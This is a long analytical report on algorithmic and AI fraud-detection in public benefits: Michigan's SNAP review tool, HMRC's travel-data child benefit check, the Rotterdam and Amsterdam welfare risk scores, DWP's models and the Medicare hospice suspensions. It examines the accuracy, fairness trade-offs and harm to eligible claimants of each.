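Michigan now uses AI in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) checks cases for errors and inconsistencies before an official approves them. MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

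Unlike MiDAS, the tool checks a case before the state pays, so a correction need not create a debt. Another difference is that, according to the state, an eligibility specialist makes every decision. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool's flags are wrong.

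Nevada has spent about $1 million on a SAS product that gives possible errors a risk score. SAS reported that the product helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for a machine-learning tool.

These tools look for payment errors, only some of which are fraud. Officials sometimes blur the difference. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool could target the cases most likely to contain a payment error and those "most likely for fraud". None of the published results separate fraud from other payment errors.

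States have a strong financial reason to buy such tools. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and Brookings found that 35 states could have to pay based on that year's rates. At those rates, a state that distributes $2 billion a year in benefits would owe between $100 million and $300 million, far more than the price of a $1 million tool.

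The error rate includes overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, but not wrongful denials of eligible people, which federal officials measure separately. Suppose a caseworker can't tell from a blurred pay stub whether a family qualifies. Wrongly approving the application can raise the state's error rate and its bill, while wrongly rejecting it leaves the main rate unchanged. A tool that flags more doubtful cases makes her face that choice more often, so a state could lower its error rate while more eligible families go without food assistance.

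## Why did a piloted British child benefit check fail when it was rolled out?

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 parents because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. About 60% of them were still entitled to the money. HMRC had piloted the check in 2024 with better results, but for the rollout it removed a safeguard, lengthened the paperwork and used less experienced staff.

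Child benefit pays about 6.9 million families £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after the first application HMRC may not hear from a parent again until the child turns 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep collecting the benefit for years. HMRC estimates that it overpays about £270 million of child benefit a year, 2% of the total, mostly because parents have not reported a change, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The results of the travel check do not show whether parents lied or forgot.

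### How the pilot worked

HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the records alone could not show where someone lived.

HMRC set aside 79 cases for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records and cleared another 527 people who seemed to have kept a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible.

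Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough base rate of at least 1.1% of all claimants wrongly receiving the benefit after leaving the country. The travel match wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants, but those 1,938 people were almost as many as it flagged correctly. If HMRC had run the match on all 6.9 million families with the same results, it would have produced about 77,000 correct flags and 67,000 wrong ones.

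### What the travel records missed

The match was meant to find parents who had left the country and not come back. A parent could wrongly appear to have emigrated if the data did not show their return, or showed a departure that never happened.

Some families returned through the Republic of Ireland. A family from Belfast might fly to Spain from their local airport, fly back to Dublin and drive home across an open border. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, the Home Office has no access to data from Dublin Airport, so its records would show the family leaving but not returning. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish parents in the rollout were eligible, which means the check was wrong about 90% of them.

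Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested that the pilot missed this problem because it probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal an error rate near 90% if someone had examined them separately. The payroll check may have hidden part of the problem by clearing some of the Northern Irish parents early.

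Other flagged parents never flew. Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who cancel late or miss the flight. The Detail reported that one flagged family had abandoned a trip because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC asked parents in the rollout for evidence that included their return tickets, which a family that had stayed at home might not have.

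HMRC could also miss a return journey because it used only flight data. A parent who flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared not to have returned. In other cases, the travel record was wrong or belonged to someone else.

Payroll records are a useful second check because faults in the travel data, such as a ferry company's missing passenger list, don't affect them. But they don't cover self-employed parents or those without a job, who, according to The Detail, make up most of the cases. A company director may also be on a British payroll while living abroad.

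### What HMRC changed after the pilot

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced officials from another benefit program. When those officials were delayed, it used temporary workers, and it thought the payroll check required too much judgment for them. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, so that HMRC would suspend payments before doing it.

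HMRC also replaced the form it used for trips to most European countries. It wanted to know whether the parents who had taken these trips still qualified under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, so the new form had 73 questions instead of 14. HMRC did not test the form or consult its own customer service specialists. HMRC thinks most of the parents in the rollout received the new form.

The other major change was unplanned. The pilot had examined the previous 12 months of travel, but the rollout covered five years, and HMRC noticed the difference only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

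In July 2025, a government board that oversees data sharing approved wider use of the travel records based on the pilot's results. HMRC had already decided to drop the early payroll check used in the pilot, but didn't tell the board. The auditors found that the rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, though the board said it would expect to hear about major ones.

### Why did precision fall from 54% to 38%?

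The National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including the people it cleared with payroll records.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
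| Ineligible share of matches | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible share of suspensions | 61% | 38% |

Moving the payroll check can't directly explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures treat the people cleared by the check as wrong flags. The move mainly affected who lost money. In the pilot, 39% of the parents whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible, compared with at least 59% in the rollout. If HMRC had done even a simple payroll check first, 5,327 eligible parents would have kept their payments, though another 8,829 would still have lost them.

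HMRC attributes the lower precision to its emergency repairs. In late October it began letting parents confirm over the phone, without documents, that they were eligible. This probably let some people who had moved abroad keep the benefit, so the true precision may have been somewhat higher than 38%. The accidental five-year search could also have lowered precision by flagging more people who had long since returned, but the auditors did not measure its effect.

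The count could also be wrong in the other direction, because it treats parents who never replied, and so lost their benefit, as ineligible. The National Audit Office does not say how many there were. A failure to reply was better evidence here than in Robodebt, where many letters went to people who had left the benefit system years earlier. A parent living in Britain would usually notice that the money had stopped and call HMRC. But some people miss letters or give up, and others prove their case late.

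The pilot shows that late evidence can change the results of a check. HMRC reversed about 14% of its original findings of ineligibility on appeal, The Detail reported. That fits an earlier Civil Service World article, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, which said the pilot had removed 2,600 people from the benefit. If 2,600 was the count before appeals, the ineligible share of suspensions fell from 71% to 61%.

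### How the public figure moved

In the autumn of 2025, HMRC said it was confident that most of its payment suspensions were correct, according to Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*. Its first figures seemed consistent with that view, because by October 31 it had confirmed that only 3,673 parents, 15% of the total, were eligible. However, most cases were still open.

A month later, the number had risen to 14,994, with 1,019 parents found ineligible and 7,781 cases open, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. On January 13, 2026, Marks told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee HMRC, that HMRC had cleared 71% of the parents and confirmed just under 5% as non-compliant. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, took this to mean about 5% of the claims were fraudulent. Marks correctly replied that the final share was more likely to be between 30% and 50%.

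| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| End of December 2025, as later corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| July 27, 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The share of ineligible parents rose so sharply because HMRC closed the easy cases first. It cleared thousands of people at once with payroll records and others after a phone call. People who had moved abroad were less likely to answer, and HMRC had to wait for their deadlines to pass. By the corrected figures, parents were ineligible in about 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December, compared with about 90% of the roughly 9,500 it closed in the next two months.

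The number of eligible parents fell from 17,048 to 13,700. Slow cases cannot explain the fall, since closing more cases should only increase the number. HMRC had also made recording errors. Its original figures included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The September letter from Marks contains the corrected December count.

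An analyst can allow for unresolved cases by calculating the result twice, first as if all of those parents were eligible and then as if all were ineligible. With the figures Marks gave in January, between 5% and 28% of the parents would prove ineligible. The final figure of about 39% is outside that range because the records were wrong. With the corrected figures, the range is 4% to 46%, which includes the final result but is too wide to support a confident claim about the scheme.

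The early counts misled people. HMRC had cleared few parents by October, which made the harm look limited, and had confirmed few ineligible claims by January, which made the check look almost useless. Both counts were low largely because HMRC had not finished its work.

### How many eligible parents lost payments?

The National Audit Office said in a press release that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. That figure apparently leaves out the 5,327 parents whom HMRC cleared with payroll records and counts only the 8,829 found eligible in other ways. HMRC had suspended payments to both groups before clearing them, so the total number of eligible claimants affected was 14,156 in April.

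The 13,700 figure in press reports was HMRC's count in March, when about 500 cases were still open. The number rose to about 14,400 in July as HMRC closed more cases and reconsidered some decisions. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reported that 23,000 families had wrongly lost their benefit, which counts every suspension as a mistake.

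The auditors' 38% and HMRC's later 39% are also compatible. In April, 507 parents whom HMRC had judged ineligible were asking it to reconsider. The auditors counted them as unresolved, while HMRC counted each as ineligible until it changed its decision.

### Was the rollout worth it?

HMRC estimates the gross savings at £60 million, before the cost of running and repairing the scheme. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of payments to a family with two children, so the estimate evidently includes payments HMRC expects to avoid in later years. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year.

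The National Audit Office thought HMRC was right to try the travel data and should keep looking for new ways to find fraud and error. It also found that HMRC had not put anyone in overall charge of the scheme or formally assessed the risks of changing it. HMRC had expected only a small administrative burden on eligible parents, even though it was going to stop their payments before they could respond.

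HMRC acted quickly once it recognized the problem. Within two to four weeks, it had brought back a simple payroll check, set up a dedicated phone team and given parents more time to reply. It also apologized and backdated the payments it restored. But some families waited longer for their cases to be resolved. HMRC had completed 76% of the eligible parents' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. It could not tell the auditors the average wait.

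HMRC also pointed to a low number of complaints and to the £3,200 it had paid 51 people in compensation. These are poor measures of harm, because parents had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the rollout, and some parents told reporters about lost income and the stress of handing over bank statements and medical records.

The Treasury Committee criticized HMRC's approach as cavalier in November 2025. At the January hearing, Hillier called the failure to anticipate the Irish border problem an "egregious error", but said the committee did not object to HMRC pursuing fraud. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then opened its own inquiry and asked for evidence by July 3, 2026 (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a report yet.

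### The restarted check

HMRC began opening new cases in March 2026, at first only 50 a week. It checks payroll records before contacting anyone and gives parents a month to reply before it suspends payments. Parents who don't reply then have another month before HMRC makes a decision. HMRC has also added ferry and rail records, excluded Northern Irish parents who traveled to Ireland and replaced the 73-question form with a much shorter one.

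A family with two children receives about £195 a month, so giving a month's notice to all 9,300 ineligible parents in the first rollout would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the claimed savings. At a precision of 38%, suspending payments before giving notice would make sense only if missing an ineligible claim did at least 1.6 times as much harm as stopping an eligible family's money.

By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compared with 39% in the first rollout. This comparison makes the new process look better than it is, because the payroll check now removes people before they are counted. Without the 5,327 people that check cleared, the first rollout's figure would also be about half. Only about 16% of the new cases had been closed, so the result could still change a lot, as it did last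 time.

HMRC had forecast savings of £350 million over five years but now expects less. To make up some of the difference, it proposes searching a longer period of travel, this time excluding absences that ended before the parent's claim began. The Department for Work and Pensions is also considering using the travel records to check its own benefits.

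## Do statistical risk scores find fraud accurately and fairly?

HMRC's travel check relied on one fact about each parent, whereas a risk score combines dozens or hundreds, none of which proves anything by itself. Agencies rarely let outsiders examine their scoring models. In the few published comparisons, the best score was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, while another did no better than caseworkers. The models that agencies or reporters tested for bias all disadvantaged some groups, but whether that was unfair depends partly on the measure of fairness used.

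### How a city builds a risk score

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city gave the model and its source code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED, and accidentally included real training records in the code behind some charts. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the model worked and how they tested it.

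The developers started with people Rotterdam had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered more than fraud, because the city was looking for any "illegality", such as failing to report a change in finances or living situation.

The software received 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighborhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It built a decision tree, a series of up to nine questions that sorts people into groups and gives each group a number. It built a second tree to correct the first one's mistakes, and kept adding trees until it had 500. To score a person, it added up their numbers from all the trees and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1.

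The city ranked every recipient by score and investigated about 1,000 a year from the top of the list. In a system like this, the cutoff usually depends on how many cases the staff can handle. If the city hires more investigators, someone whose record hasn't changed can come under investigation. The cutoff therefore need not match the probability of fraud at which an investigation would do more good than harm.

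Some investigations only involved checking documents. In others, officials visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### How past suspicions bias a new model

How an agency chose its past investigations can distort what a model learns from them. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and themed investigations. A themed investigation could cover, for example, every young man on welfare in one neighborhood.

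Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men on welfare are breaking the rules. Anonymous tips are right 40% of the time, and random checks find a violation 20% of the time. The city investigates 200 women, 150 because of tips and 50 at random, and finds 70 violations. It also investigates 200 men, 50 because of tips and 150 at random, and finds 50 violations. In the training data, 35% of the women and 25% of the men broke the rules, so the model rates women as riskier, even though the only difference is that people reported them more often.

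The next year's investigations may seem to confirm the mistake. The city now investigates women with high scores, who also have other risk factors, and finds more violations among them than among men chosen at random. Men with the same risk factors score lower because they are men, so the city investigates fewer of them and gets few labels that could correct the model. Training on a random sample would avoid this, but the city would have to investigate more people to find enough violations to learn from.

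Braun and colleagues could not determine which groups this kind of bias affected in Rotterdam, but they found that the city's training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important variable by far, and younger people got higher scores.

### Was Rotterdam's score better than chance?

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found some violation in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means that the model's choices were right one and a half times as often, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and about 685 people would be investigated without any violation being found.

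Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but such a small gain is a weak reason to search someone's home.

To test for bias, the reporters made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to be scored in the highest-risk tenth. When they changed the variables for command of Dutch in the same way, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people who spoke it well to be scored in that tenth. Combining several traits had a larger effect. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

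This method shows which traits raised a person's score, but not whether people with those traits broke the rules more often, because the city did not release the labels. The model may have overestimated the risk for women or estimated it correctly.

Rotterdam's developers had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it never used that code. The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

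France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against people with low incomes or disabilities, which is hard to prove or disprove without an audit.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam began designing a score called Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes of the national childcare benefits scandal. Caseworkers already screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to replace that screening and lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. It also hoped to keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To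 Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review article. They used a type of model that lets officials see how each fact affects a score.

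Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on past applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as wrong if the application did not deserve an investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
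|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but blameless applicants were more likely to be flagged if they were not Dutch. The city decided to equalize the share of blameless applicants who were flagged (the last row), because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly between groups. Blameless applicants with non-Western nationalities were also nearly twice as likely to be flagged as those with Western ones.

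The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the opposite among applications that had not deserved it. The gap nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

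The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause.

In mid-2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

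Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may explain part of the gap. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman. If the same gap appeared across many more wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation.

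Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting for nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background overall could leave the model unfair to particular groups, such as migrant women.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom it had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this choice also needed defending. His objection was reasonable because the pilot did not show that the model was more biased than the caseworkers. The better reason to stop was that the model required more investigations without being noticeably more accurate.

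In September 2025, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, still claimed that the model could select applications better than staff. It listed the tool as out of use but did not mention the pilot's results.

### Why a score can't satisfy every measure of fairness

Suppose an agency scores two groups of people. Fraud is twice as common in group A as in group B, and the system catches 60% of the fraudsters in each. The agency can give both groups the same precision or the same false positive rate, but not both.

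| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| **With equal precision** | | |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |
| **With equal false positive rates** | | |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 135 |
| Precision | 50% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |

When precision is equal in both groups, an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same precision it must also have more wrong ones, and those wrong flags fall on fewer innocent people.

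The relationship is:

false positive rate = odds of fraud in the group × wrong flags per correct flag × sensitivity

If the odds of fraud differ between groups, then precision, the false positive rate or sensitivity must differ too, unless the system never flags an innocent person. Precision and the false positive rate can both be equal across groups only if sensitivity differs. For example, the system could catch 40% of the fraudsters in group A and 90% in group B, and wrongly flag 80 people in A and 90 in B. Precision would then be 50% and the false positive rate 10% in both groups, but a fraudster in group A would be six times as likely to escape detection.

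Amsterdam's first model shows the same conflict. The published figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data deserved investigation, and 47% of the Dutch ones. Those shares may not reflect real differences in behavior, because deciding what deserved investigation was partly subjective, as the city admitted.

### Are unequal false positive rates unfair in themselves?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates do not in themselves show that a risk score is unfair. His starting example is COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Yet a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. The false positive rates differed because the two groups had different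 recorded rearrest rates.

Long compares this to a teacher who grades two sections of a class by the same standard. In both sections, 20% of the Bs she gives should have been As. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and she gives 2 of them a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second, 10 papers deserve an A and she gives 4 of them a B, a rate of 40%. A student in the second section can complain about his grade, but he can't blame his section, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in the other one.

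Long holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of error. If an unnecessary investigation does the same harm to everyone, the agency should investigate anyone whose probability of fraud is above a single cutoff. To equalize false positive rates, it would have to lower the cutoff for the group with less fraud or raise it for the group with more. It would then investigate some people but not others who were equally likely to have committed fraud. Different cutoffs can still be fair if mistakes do more harm to one group, for example because its members have no savings to live on during a delay.

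Amsterdam's officials disagreed because they thought the share of wrong flags measured only the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable groups. Equal precision across groups does not help an innocent applicant who has to hand over bank statements because she resembles people who broke the rules.

The stronger reply is that Long's argument depends on scores that correctly reflect each person's probability of fraud, and biased records can make a bad score look correct. In the earlier example with anonymous tips, a model that gave women a 35% risk and men a 25% risk would match its training data perfectly, although the true risk was 20% for both. Long acknowledges a similar problem with COMPAS, where rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending.

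An agency that finds unequal false positive rates should check a random sample from each group before changing the cutoffs. If the groups' fraud rates really differ, equalizing the false positive rates would put some people under investigation on weaker evidence. If the difference in recorded fraud comes from past targeting, the agency should correct the scores.

### How Britain's systems compare with random checks

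DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which help people who can't wait for their first benefit payment. The department made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

The model sends high-risk requests to caseworkers, mixed with a randomly chosen control group. Caseworkers can't see the scores or tell which requests the model selected. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud. Requests referred by the model were delayed by a median of one day, so a wrong flag did less harm than in most of the other systems.

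The threefold improvement is not enough to work out how many flags were right. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, about 3% of the flags would be correct. DWP's top official, Peter Schofield, told MPs in December 2025 that the department had no formal program of random checks to measure the exact share of requests that were fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). He put fraud in advances at between zero and £60 million in 2024-25. For average-sized advances, the top of that range would imply that 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, and even then only about 22% of the flags would be right.

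Caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years, which saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP could not tell the auditors what the model had cost.

The department also compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud among the people flagged. The model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals. This is more worrying than a difference in false positive rates, because it suggests that the model overestimated the risk for these groups. Long's argument would not justify that. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP had enough data to test. DWP still judged the model reasonable and proportionate.

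DWP's much larger program, Targeted Case Review, mostly uses simple rules based on signs of error to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. Officials and contractors reviewed 1.15 million claims between 2022-23 and 2024-25. In 2024-25, they found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, compared with 24% in DWP's separate random sample.

The rules may still have been useful. DWP told the auditors that reviewers were looking for larger errors, whereas the random sample counted any error of 10 pence or more. The program saved an estimated £581 million and cost £358 million over the three years. But these figures do not show whether the rules saved more than random reviews would have. Random reviews would also not single out any group.

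In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many suspicions officials had upheld and how the results differed between groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures.

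That answer can be true even if a model chooses which claims to review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. The difference may matter little to a claimant, whose payments can be suspended if she doesn't send evidence within two weeks. A reviewer who suspects fraud refers the claim to investigators.

DWP already chooses some claims for Targeted Case Review at random, to look for new kinds of error. It could have the same staff review claims chosen by the model, by the existing rules and at random, without telling them how each claim was chosen. Comparing the money recovered and the share of claims in each group that turned out to be correct would show whether the model was worth using.

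## When is it justified to stop payments before fraud is proved?

Stopping payments before fraud is proved is most justified against a business that bills large sums for services nobody received and can disappear before investigators arrive. In the spring of 2026, the US government stopped Medicare payments to almost 800 hospices and home health agencies around Los Angeles. Hospice fraud did occur there and was probably common, but nobody appears to have published how many of the suspensions were correct.

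### The campaign against hospices

A hospice provides care, mostly in patients' own homes, to people whom doctors expect to live six months or less. Medicare pays the hospice a daily rate for each patient, and the patient agrees to give up treatment aimed at a cure.

On March 16, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, chaired by Vice President JD Vance. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud*, its work includes tightening eligibility checks, adding controls before payment and breaking up fraud networks.

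A month later, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, suspended payments to 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies in Southern California. The authorities suspected about $600 million in fraudulent spending, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*. CMS (2026) announced that by May 13 the number of suspended hospices had risen to 773 and the government was holding $70 million. The suspended agencies had received $1.4 billion from Medicare the year before, according to CMS's *Medicare Enrollment Moratoria Target Home Health, Hospice, and DMEPOS Suppliers*. In *$1.3 Billion Frozen in Sweeping California Hospice Fraud Crackdown*, Delfin (2026) seems to have mistaken roughly a year of payments for the amount withheld.

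CMS reportedly chose the agencies partly through AI-assisted reviews of billing data, according to Duane Morris' *U.S. Government Puts Fraud And Abuse Focus On Hospice Care In California* (2026). In May, CMS promised "advanced data analytics" but did not explain what part AI had played in the suspensions. Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, reporting that the April suspensions concerned each hospice's live discharge rate for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It adds that industry experts did not know what rate had triggered them. Both accounts could be true, since an AI system can select hospices by a single rate.

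### What a live discharge rate measures

The live discharge rate is the share of departing patients who leave a hospice alive. Because hospice patients are expected to die soon, a high rate may mean that the hospice enrolled people who weren't dying. Federal prosecutors charged an operator in Anaheim, California, whose hospice reportedly had a rate of about 85%. CMS said this was nearly five times the national average, which implies an average of about 17%.

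Patients also leave hospices alive for innocent reasons. They may change their minds about treatment, move away, switch to another hospice or improve so much that they no longer qualify, according to CAHSAH (2026), California's trade association for home care. Dementia, heart disease and lung disease are the most common diagnoses among these patients. Doctors find it hard to predict how long people with these illnesses will live, so a hospice that takes many dementia patients may have a higher rate of live discharge than one that mostly takes people with advanced cancer.

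Medicare's rules can also raise the live discharge rate. A hospice may have to discharge a patient whose condition stabilizes, and if she declines again and returns, she can appear in the data more than once. Loving Hands Hospice (2026), one of the suspended hospices in Los Angeles, made this point in its defense. Keeping her enrolled would avoid a live discharge, but Medicare would be paying for someone who did not qualify. Long enrollments are also a warning sign of fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Program Integrity in the Medicare Hospice Benefit* (2026). An honest hospice can therefore look suspicious whether it discharges a stable patient or keeps her enrolled.

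Many hospices are small, so chance can also produce a high rate. Suppose every patient at an honest hospice has a 17% chance of leaving alive. If 20 patients leave in a year, the hospice has about a 4% chance of recording a rate of at least 35%, about twice the average. If 200 leave, the chance is close to zero. A rate of 85% would be almost impossible by chance at a hospice of either size, so a rate that extreme is strong evidence that something unusual is happening. A moderately high rate at a small hospice is only weak evidence of this.

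The rate also misses some of the worst fraud. *Thinking About This Moment in Medicare Enforcement* (Nelson, 2026) describes a Southern California case in which prosecutors allege that a hospice operator bought information about people who had recently died and billed Medicare for caring for them. Those patients would presumably have appeared in the records as deaths.

### What counts as a credible allegation of fraud?

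The Affordable Care Act of 2010 allows CMS to suspend payments when there is a "credible allegation of fraud". Under CMS's regulation, the allegation can come from any source, including *claims data mining*, a search of billing records for suspicious patterns. Under the statute, a call to a fraud hotline is not enough without further evidence. CMS must also consult its parent department's inspector general.

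Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a minimum probability of fraud for suspending payments. CMS can search its records, treat a resulting flag as an allegation and suspend payments without further evidence, even if no patient or employee has complained. It may also choose to ask for more evidence first.

CMS normally warns a provider before suspending its payments, but it can skip the warning if it thinks notice would put Medicare's money at risk. Under the regulation, the provider then has at least 15 days to send a written rebuttal, though Duane Morris warns that contractors may allow less. Providers have no administrative appeal. Foley & Lardner, which advises providers, says that rebuttals are unlikely to succeed and that lawsuits often fail because the courts lack jurisdiction. A few providers have won relief in bankruptcy court.

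A Medicare suspension is generally limited to 180 days at first, but one based on suspected fraud can last 18 months. It can last longer if the inspector general is considering the case or the Justice Department asks for more time. CMS must check every 180 days whether there is good cause to end it. The suspended agencies received an average of about $1.75 million from Medicare in the previous year, so an agency receiving that average would go without about $860,000 in payments before the first check.

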